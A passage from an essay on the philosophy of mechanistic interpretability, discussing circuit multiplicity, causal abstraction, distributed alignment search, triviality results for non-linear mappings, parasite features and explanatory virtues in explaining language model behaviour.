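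A circuit may succeed in isolation by a method that the full model doesn't use. The three connections that Chen and colleagues removed from GPT-2 reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. They form a path through head 7 in layer 10, which appears to be a head that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right answer's score, because it lowers the score of names it attends to. In isolation, nothing directs this head's attention, so it might lower John's score more than Mary's just because John appears twice.

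### Whether it matters that there are several

One reply is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues studied a task in which models continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D A B C, the next token should be D. They used common tokens for some prompts and rare ones for others, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with one kind of token generally worked with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, so the tests weren't too weak to find one.

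Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, doubts that this reply works in general. To test whether two auditors who studied the same model would reach the same conclusion, Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 and the names task. Fewer than half produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

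Some of these circuits are answers to different questions, since the settings included the type of ablation. But 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when Mahale kept the measure of performance the same, and 27% still disagreed when the statements mentioned only layers and the circuits were the same size. The circuits' behaviour also agreed barely more often than chance. Both Mahale and Makou and colleagues could be right, because Makou and colleagues changed the prompts and kept one method, whereas Mahale mainly changed the method. Circuits found in the same way may be interchangeable even if circuits found in different ways are not. Mahale tested only one model and one task.

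Another reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. It may be enough that it lets us predict and control what the model does. From an interventionist point of view, whether that is enough depends on which what-if questions we want to answer. Two circuits might give the same predictions about how the model's answer changes when we replace 443 with 453, and either would then explain how the answer depends on the question. Their predictions could still differ about what happens if we ablate a particular head, and an experiment could show which is right.

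If each circuit correctly identifies some of the components that matter, both are incomplete but neither is false. It would be false to claim that either one is the only circuit responsible. Standard methods can encourage this mistake. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that they return a single circuit for each task, even if the model handles some prompts differently from others.

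In other cases, the alternatives are parts of one fuller explanation. Yavuz asked three models questions such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, about the film's main character, changed the answer to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that, in one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer. Across the three models, copying all 12 activations changed the answer to 28 questions. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

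The neurons' effects mostly added up, like votes. In a close election, many different groups of voters could each have changed the result, but these groups aren't rival explanations of it, because the full count explains it. Yavuz found these alternative subsets of neurons mainly when the model only weakly preferred its original answer, as we would expect if the neurons work like votes. By Woodward's standard P*, the best explanation would give every neuron's contribution, not just the smallest group that was enough to change the answer.

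### The grain that the score takes for granted

Before researchers can score a circuit, they have to choose its components, such as heads, neurons or connections. The score compares circuits built from those components, but it doesn't test whether the components were the right ones. Requiring the circuit to be minimal doesn't test this either. That requirement excludes heads that make no difference, but a circuit built from heads must include a whole head even if only a small part of what it computes matters.

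A circuit's score can change a great deal depending on whether the test keeps only the selected connections or every outgoing connection of the components involved. When Makou and colleagues scored their circuits both ways, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But Miller and colleagues found that keeping only the selected connections gave the names circuit a higher score, so no simple rule converts one kind of score into the other.

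To find out which details matter, researchers need to intervene inside the components they have chosen. Wang and colleagues did this with the heads that detect the repeated name, which might pass on the name itself, "John", or only the position where it first appeared. When they patched in activations from sentences with a different position signal, the model's preference for the right name fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the heads that receive the signal. When they patched in activations from sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large.

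At this point in the circuit, the name has almost no effect once we fix the position, so "where the repeated name first appeared" describes the cause better than "John" or the head's exact activations. The faithfulness score would have been the same whether the head passed on the name or the position, because keeping a head keeps everything it passes on.

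## Causal abstraction: when a network can be said to follow an algorithm

The position where a repeated name first appeared is a variable in a simple algorithm that researchers think GPT-2 follows. To support this claim, they need to match the algorithm's variables with activations in the network and test the match. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to do both. Roughly, a network follows an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always give matching results. Correct answers alone don't show which algorithm a network follows, because column addition gives the same sums as the method that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

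### Matching interventions in two models

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define what it takes for a brain or a network to implement a computation. The definition starts with causal models, which consist of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that gives its value from the values of others, called its parents. To run the model, we start with the variables that have no parents and work out the rest in order. The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant, so that its parents no longer affect it.

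A neural network is a causal model whose variables are activations and whose rules come from its weights. An algorithm is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, intermediate results and output. Let L be the network, the low-level model, and H the algorithm, the high-level one. To compare them, we need a function τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Together they form an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

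τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. We can therefore use the algorithm to correctly predict the translated result of each of these interventions.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation that matches each of these variables to a separate group of network variables. Network variables with no counterpart in the algorithm go into a leftover group. For each of the algorithm's variables, a function π translates the values of its group into a value of that variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the translations built from these functions form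 an exact transformation.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that we can always break such a simplification down into leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of the same variable, as when we replace a list of shades with "red or not red". The simplified model stays accurate only if the lost detail makes no further difference to the effects once the values of the model's remaining variables are fixed.

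### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Two triangles followed by two squares should get a "yes", and so should a triangle and a square followed by a circle and a star. Humans and chimpanzees can do the task, but some researchers doubted that neural networks could learn it in a general way.

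The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. With 0 and 1 standing for two kinds of object, its rules are:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Here A₁ to A₄ are the objects, B₁ and B₂ record whether each pair matches, and C is 1 for "yes".

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that implements this algorithm. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit takes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with 0, an operation called ReLU. The units in the first hidden layer are:

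h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. Let a be h₁ + h₂ and b be h₃ + h₄, so that each is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two of these, which together equal |a − b|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

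Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

The network's answer is "yes" if Y is 0 and "no" if Y is positive. When only one pair matches, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. When neither matches, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. (The last two weights have to be negative, because with +0.99 the network would wrongly answer "no" to two mismatched pairs.)

To match the network with the algorithm, we pair h₁ and h₂ with B₁, h₃ and h₄ with B₂, and Y with C. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover group. The function for B₁ gives 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, so it ignores which of the two objects was the 1. The function for B₂ does the same with h₃ and h₄.

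We can now test the correspondence on the input (1, 1, 1, 0), where only the first pair has equal values. We run the network on another input, whose first pair is (1, 0), save h₁ and h₂, and patch them into the original run. The corresponding intervention in the algorithm changes B₁ from 1 to 0.

| | Ordinary run on (1, 1, 1, 0) | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| h₃ and h₄ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
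| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network's output | 0.01, so "no" | 0, so "yes" |
| B₁ and B₂ in the algorithm | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | "no" | "yes" |

The objects in the first pair of the input still match, but both models now answer as if they didn't.

A patch like this, used to compare a network with an algorithm, is called an interchange intervention. It is a more demanding test than checking whether a patch changes the answer, because the new answer must match the one the algorithm predicts. Researchers score the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted answer.

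The example simplifies one in *Causal Abstraction* that has three shapes and therefore 81 possible inputs. When both pairs' units are patched from two other inputs, the match holds for all 81³, or 531,441, combinations of an original input and two sources.

But it wouldn't hold for every setting of the units. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which no input can do. Our function would translate this as a match because they are equal, but the network would treat the first pair as a mismatch. If the second pair were (1, 0), the algorithm would output "no" and the network would output "yes". The definition of constructive abstraction avoids this problem by covering only values that some input produces in the network.

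### Why trained networks need a rotation

In that example, the researchers chose the weights so that each of the algorithm's variables had its own neurons. Training usually separates the variables less neatly. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the task. It learned to answer perfectly, but they could find no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm perfectly.

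They explain why with an even smaller network, which answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer contains the two inputs rotated by 20°. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network correctly answers "true". It also gets the other three inputs right.

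Suppose we think the network stores its first input in h₁ and its second in h₂. We run it on (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.94, and patch in the value of h₁ from (1, 1), which is 0.60. Both stored inputs should now be 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". But the network's total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and it outputs "false".

The patch failed because each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the activations back by 20° gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. We can copy the first coordinate from the run on (1, 1), then rotate the result forward again. This gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true". The network does follow the algorithm, but we can see this only after changing the variables we use to describe it.

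Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a redescription a translation. It is a one-to-one mapping, so it loses no information about the network's state. They define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted translation, and they call this relation abstraction under translation. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we permit, such as only rotations or any one-to-one mapping.

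### Learning the rotation

A layer of a language model can have thousands of dimensions, so researchers need a program to find the right rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions to search for. The program then takes a base input and a source input, and uses the algorithm to work out what the answer to the base should be if one variable took its value from the source. It rotates the layer's activations from both runs, copies the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, reverses the rotation, and runs the rest of the network.

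If the network's answer differs from the algorithm's, the program adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many pairs of inputs, using gradient descent, the procedure that developers use to train networks. The network's own weights stay the same throughout. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the patch as:

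r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The matrix Q contains the directions that the program has learned. Multiplying an activation by QᵀQ keeps only the part along those directions, and multiplying it by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. The new activation therefore matches the source along the learned directions and the base in every other respect.

With this method, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a match with 100% IIA for their trained same-or-different network. They also got 100% for a language model that judged whether one sentence implied another that differed from it by a single word. The algorithm for this second task had a variable for whether one of the differing words implied the other, as "dog" implies "mammal".

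In the language model, however, the researchers could divide the directions for this variable into a part for each word, so the model had stored the two words, not the relation between them. They couldn't divide the variables in the same-or-different network this way, so that network did seem to store whether each pair matched. IIA was perfect in both cases, so the researchers had to look inside the variable to find the difference.

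*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca, using a version that also learns how many dimensions to use for each variable.

Most of this work assumes that a rotation or other linear mapping is enough to find the variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable that needs a non-linear mapping. But Róbert Csordás and colleagues found one in small networks they had trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of an activation encoded the symbol and its size encoded the symbol's position, so two positions could share a single line. Researchers need more flexible mappings to find variables like these.

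### When any algorithm fits any network

Allowing every possible mapping makes the test far too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some activations in that layer would produce that output.
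4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

They prove that any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network under some one-to-one translation. The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they would take on other inputs, the kind researchers normally use.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why. If every input leaves different activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input and then itself compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. And if each output has some activations that would produce it, the mapping can turn a patched state into one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

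A model that adds by combining a rough total with a last digit would therefore also count as adding column by column, or by any other correct method that fits into the network. We would learn nothing about how it adds by establishing that it follows a particular algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had already shown that one tiny network can match an algorithm in many ways, but this result applies to almost any network and algorithm.

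The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, so the researchers tested whether a program could learn one. They first used a small network trained on the same-or-different task. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show that the comparisons within each pair were easier to find earlier in the network. With a flexible, non-linear mapping, this difference disappeared. The most complex mappings reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

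They also matched a simple algorithm for the indirect object task to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm's one inner variable records the order of the names in the sentence. Only the two largest models had learned the task, but flexible mappings matched the algorithm to models of every size, and matched it perfectly to untrained models.

The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex mapping, IIA was almost perfect from the start. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. If an untrained network passes the test, passing can't be good evidence that a trained network follows the algorithm.

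Linear mappings did better in this respect, because their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. On the same-or-different task, the flexible mappings reached only about 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, probably because they weren't powerful enough. On the indirect object task, their IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the data used to learn the mapping.

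Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that a network uses, but if they allow any mapping, they can find whatever they look for. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be, and researchers face the same problem with probes.

### Triviality arguments

Philosophers had already discussed a similar problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost any physical object performs almost any computation. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A and C. A rock warming in the sun goes through a series of different states. If we label the first four A, B, A and C, the rock has apparently run the program. Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running a word processor by this standard.

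David Chalmers replied that to implement a computation, a system must have parts that correspond to the computation's parts and affect one another in the corresponding ways, not just a matching sequence of states. The labels on the rock don't meet this requirement, because we can't tell from them what the rock would have done if the program had received another input.

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, but the mappings in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues also meet it. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the original ones.

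They illustrate the problem with an odd circuit for the same-or-different task. One part records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else uses this record. Another part works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part records whether the second pair matches, but we can infer it, because the second pair matches exactly when the record and the final answer agree. We can therefore translate the circuit's states into states of the ordinary algorithm.

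Suppose we want to change B₁ to 0, so that the first pair counts as a mismatch. Changing the unused record alone won't affect the answer, so we also have to rewrite the rule for the final answer to make the circuit answer "yes" when the second pair doesn't match. The definition allows this intervention, and the circuit then does what the algorithm predicts. But it seems that the circuit never really compared the results of the two comparisons.

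One response is to permit only natural mappings, or to require an independent reason to think that the network represents the variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard think interventionism alone can't justify such restrictions. On that view, explaining something means answering what-if questions about it and showing how to control it, and even a very strange mapping does this perfectly for every intervention it covers.

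### False matches with simple mappings

Allowing only simple mappings doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also find variables that a network doesn't use.

In their example, an algorithm chooses a singular verb if the subject of a sentence is a man and a plural verb if it is a woman, so it would continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But a model's activations may contain one direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A mapping can define a new variable that lies between these two directions. When this variable is patched from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the difference in gender pushes the model towards a plural verb.

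The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature, and they found one for this rule in a Pythia model with about a billion weights. They also proved that a linear mapping of this kind must exist whenever the activations separate the two groups of inputs clearly enough and contain a direction that controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The made-up grammar rule would not mislead anyone, but the researchers also found a more worrying case. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and it might do so by carrying. If it does, patching the carry variable from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations didn't find a variable that did this reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping did.

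Removing the two dimensions that this mapping used barely lowered the model's accuracy, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a comparison case, where the subject of a sentence does determine whether the verb is singular or plural, the two corresponding directions could point the same way. A similar mapping could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, even though a carry adds 10.

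The small fall in accuracy isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the missing dimensions, as GPT-2's backup heads did. But together the results suggest that the model doesn't use the variable to add. Like the barometer reading, the direction that registered the carry had no causal effect on the outcome, and the mapping connected it to another direction that did affect the answer.

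### Asking an explanation to predict

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that if we permit every mapping between a network and an algorithm, the network implements a huge number of algorithms. They think abstraction under translation is a useful minimal definition of implementation, but that not every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much. A good explanation should also help us predict what the network will do on inputs we haven't tested.

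They think the minimal definition provides almost everything we could ask for if we want to explain only how one unchanging network responds to a fixed list of inputs. But we rarely want only this. We usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and tasks such as summarising a text have no complete list of inputs. We may also want to know how the system will behave after further training.

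Suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect success with arrows too. If the child fails, we would conclude that whatever we had identified as B₂ represented sameness, at best, only for a limited range of objects.

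A mapping tailored to the inputs already tested gives us no reason to expect it to work on arrows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' flexible mappings did poorly on new names, which fits this view. These results don't prove that the models worked in some other way, because a program might also fail to learn a correct mapping when it has too few examples.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that the most exact match may not be the best explanation. Imagine a network that follows the same-or-different algorithm on every input except one. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, but the simpler algorithm might be more useful for predicting what the network will do elsewhere. It would also let us say that the network makes a mistake on that input by treating two different objects as the same.

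Work by Huang and colleagues has been cited as evidence that algorithms found inside a model can help with prediction. They tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price is between two limits. The researchers used distributed alignment search, with linear mappings, to find the variables that the model used on ordinary questions. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as by replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign.

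Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model computes the same variables on a new question as on familiar ones. It takes the value of a variable from the new question and patches it into familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If the resulting answers match the algorithm's predictions, the method predicts that the model will get the new question right.

The researchers measured each method by the chance that it ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. On ordinary price questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, while a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.955. When they changed the currency, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. The model's confidence scored at most 0.631. On the indirect object task with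 names from another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, against 0.767 for the model's confidence.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten cases, which covered five tasks with two kinds of change each, and it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. This is good evidence that knowing which variables a model uses can help predict how it will handle unfamiliar questions. It is weaker evidence about which mappings to permit, because the researchers didn't compare their linear mappings with more flexible ones. They also predicted only whether the model would answer correctly, and a variable might help with that even if the rest of the proposed algorithm was wrong.

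The study also compared variables' scores on the intervention test (IIA) with how well they predicted correct answers. Variables with higher IIA were generally better predictors, but once IIA was close to 100%, further increases did not improve prediction. Some variables in early layers had very high IIA and still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidates have similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that better predicts the model's behaviour.

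## Whether intervention tests can choose the right level

If a variable helps us predict a model's answers to unfamiliar questions, the model probably uses it. We still have to decide whether to explain the answer 647 by citing such variables, the steps the model wrote or particular attention heads. According to the following argument, intervention tests can't make this decision for us:

1. A correct explanation must get right what the outcome depends on.
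2. For a single output, explanations at several levels can all do this.
3. Proportionality and invariance rank these explanations only after someone has chosen the variables, the explanandum and the range of interventions, and experiments don't make those choices.

Therefore, intervention tests alone don't pick out the right level.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise faces an objection.

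### Whether an explanation has to get the dependences right

The audience for an explanation can affect which true explanation we should give, but not which explanations are true. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for explaining AI systems, describes explanations as "not purely objective artefacts", because the recipient's beliefs and background knowledge shape them. But a false explanation doesn't become correct when someone finds it satisfying. For example, a teacher might be happy with Claude's statement that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, and would then expect the wrong result when a researcher changed the features involved.

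Other critics would say that the first premise requires too little. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a higher standard for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. They require an explanation to refer to real parts of the model, make testable predictions and trace a step-by-step causal chain. Since the premise states only a minimum, someone can accept it and still add requirements like these.

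Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can confirm a mechanism by experiment and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, even though we would expect someone who knew what a behaviour depended on to be able to change it. A likely reason, they say, is that the mechanism may be one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. In that case, the explanation is true but omits other causes.

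### Whether explanations at several levels can all be true

Some explanations that pass similar tests contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that analysed the same model doing the same algorithmic task. Each team's explanation seemed valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other. At least one explanation must be wrong, and an experiment where the two predict different results could show which.

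An explanation can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Eftekharizadeh cites work on patching in which an intervention changed the output through a dormant pathway, not through the part of the activations that the researchers credited. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that neuroscientists have similar difficulty inferring mechanisms from observations.

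These cases are a reason to be cautious about accepting two explanations of one answer. But the premise requires only that explanations at different levels are sometimes compatible, and examples are easy to find. A head's exact activations and the digit they encode, for instance, can both cause the same answer.

Jaegwon Kim and other philosophers have argued that a high-level cause is redundant if the physical details are already enough to produce the effect. On this view, the exact activations, not the digit, caused the model to answer 647. Interventionists reply that the digit is a cause if changing it would change the answer. That is enough to support the premise, but it doesn't show that the digit gives the better explanation.

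### What the tests take for granted

A researcher has to make several choices before running any test. *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (2026) lists some of them: a probe restricts what the researcher can read out of the network, a patch specifies an intervention, and a circuit analysis proposes a set of components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a set of examples. The choice of examples can change the ranking. "Professor or not" went from last place to a tie for first because the researcher stopped testing other experts.

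Proportionality also applies to fewer cases than this debate suggests. Franklin-Hall notes that philosophers have formulated it to compare coarse and fine descriptions of one cause. It doesn't straightforwardly apply when one explanation treats a system as a black box and the other describes its parts, and it doesn't compare earlier and later causes, such as the written 644 and a head that reads it. Siegel and Craver consider it an open question whether ideas like proportionality can help us choose a level when we explain how a system works by describing its parts.

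Appealing to Woodward's standard P* would not help a defender of the tests choose between the trace and the circuit. Under P*, a complete account of the run would rank highest, and that account contains both.

Could we restrict the variables instead? Franklin-Hall thinks that interventionism gets into trouble because it accepts anything with at least two values as a variable, and that it needs a smaller set of "proper" ones. She considers three ways to choose them:

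- We could use whatever variables scientists use. She calls this defeatist, because it turns a philosophical theory into "a puffed-up science report". It would be especially unhelpful for neural networks, since researchers disagree about whether to study heads, neurons or directions in the activations.
- We could require variables to be natural properties. She is wary of this too, because we would probably have to consult the sciences to find out which properties are natural. But she thinks it is at least honest about needing something that interventionism doesn't provide.
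- We could prefer variables that we are able to manipulate, as the philosopher John Campbell suggests. We can easily change what people do by talking to them, but not by adjusting their neurons, so Campbell's rule might favour psychological explanations of behaviour.

Under Campbell's rule, the best explanation of a language model's answer would depend on a person's access to the model. Someone with the weights of GPT-OSS-20B can change any activation as easily as a word in the prompt, so the rule doesn't favour either level. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot can change the prompt but not the activations, so the rule favours the prompt. This dependence on access is reasonable if we want to know what that person should try, but strange if we want to know what produced the answer.

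### One correct explanation or several

Many researchers would reject the third premise because they think the network itself determines the right variables. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, quote other researchers who hope to find "the true, disentangled features" or to carve networks "at their joints". On this view, one explanation is correct regardless of what anyone wants to know.

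Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network which has learned to generalise contains structure that explains its behaviour. They call the ideal description of this structure the ur-explanation and hold that it is unique. On their view, our explanations are better or worse approximations to it.

They use this idea to define explanatory faithfulness. Suppose an explanation E predicts an internal state sᵢ for each layer i of a model, and xᵢ is the state the model has. E is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs D to the extent that, for inputs in D:

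sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

Requiring an explanation to match the model's intermediate states is stricter than faithfulness as Wang and colleagues measured it for circuits, which concerns only the output. Column addition and the method Claude used for 36 + 59 both give 95, but they predict different intermediate states, so at most one would match Claude's.

The view is right about rival claims at the same level. Either Claude carried the 1 or it didn't, and our interests can't change that. But the definition seems less able to settle which level is right. A complete copy of the network would match every activation perfectly, so by the definition alone, the best explanation would be the most detailed one possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a more compressed description of the algorithm that people can understand, but they then have to decide how much to compress it, which again means choosing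 a level.

Comparing an algorithm with activations also requires a translation between them, because the algorithm uses values such as "a total near 92" while the activations are thousands of numbers. If any translation is allowed, then by Sutter and colleagues' theorem nearly every algorithm fits. And if E has to match every activation, an explanation could be scored lower for leaving out a component that has no effect on the answer.

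The definition depends on the set of inputs D, and its choice of what to explain also favours some explanations over others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that we want to explain how a network generalises, which is an important question but a different one from why a model gave one answer on one occasion. They also exclude the sampling method, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. A trace is the result of many such picks, so an explanation that relies on the model having happened to write "644" would fall at least partly outside their definition. These choices therefore count against trace explanations before anyone has done an experiment.

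Williams and colleagues defend pluralism, the view that we need several kinds of explanation for different purposes. They compare networks to living things, which have mechanisms within mechanisms. One biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a brain circuit, while another explains it by the opening and closing of channels in the neuron's membrane. Neither account is more mechanistic than the other. Williams and colleagues think we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what the network does.

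Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a network's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Depending on the settings, it may find a few broad features or many narrow ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. People who expect a single correct list of features see this as a problem, while pluralists think both lists may be useful.

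Intervention tests can help us choose the right level of explanation, but they can't settle the choice alone. Suppose a program finds one feature for numbers ending in 6, but with other settings it finds separate features for 26, 36 and 46. If swapping the narrow features for one another never changes the last digit of a sum, the broad feature is enough to explain that digit. The swaps would still change the total, so we would need the narrow features to explain that. The network determines both results, but we have to choose which part of the answer to explain.

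Pluralism is less attractive if people use it to excuse contradictions. The two teams that described inconsistent mechanisms had not found two useful perspectives on the same model. Williams and colleagues' standard would count against at least one of their accounts, since a false account of a mechanism will wrongly predict the effect of some intervention.

### Simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often choose between theories by looking for explanatory virtues, such as simplicity or the ability to connect many observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from several philosophical traditions and give most of them a formula, so that researchers can compare explanations of networks consistently. They count a property as a virtue only if it reliably indicates that an explanation is true.

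For example, they measure co-explanation, which is how well an explanation accounts for observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each one separately. If E is the explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the observations, the formula is:

Co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

In an invented example, a researcher edits a written total in two runs, and the model follows the edit both times. One explanation is that the model follows each edit with probability ½, independently of the other. Both edits then succeed with probability ¼, and co-explanation is log₂ (¼ ÷ ¼), or 0 bits. Another explanation is that some feature of the prompt, shared by the two runs, makes the model follow either both edits or neither, with equal probability. Each edit still succeeds with probability ½, but both now succeed with probability ½, so co-explanation is log₂ (½ ÷ ¼), or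 1 bit. Their measure of unification is the average of co-explanation over all the data that might have occurred.

This is a good reason to prefer a single rule about when a model follows its trace to a separate success rate for every step. Simplicity is less helpful because it can mean several things, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that its different forms may rank explanations differently. They define three:

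- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation. A circuit of 26 heads is more parsimonious than one of 1,158 connections, even though a head is much more complicated than a connection.
- Conciseness is the length of the explanation in bits, relative to a background theory. A shorter explanation is more concise.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation.

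A table of the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers would fill thousands of pages, so it is far less concise than the equation Y = X₁ + X₂. But a very short program can print the table, so the two are almost equally simple by the third measure.

Another virtue on their list comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks good explanations are hard to vary. We shouldn't be able to adjust them easily to fit whatever we observe. Let k(E) be the complexity of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase:

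log P(data | E) − k(E)

This test penalises an explanation for including a special exception it doesn't need, but it doesn't choose a level. A few small edits couldn't turn an account in terms of written steps into one in terms of attention heads, so both might pass.

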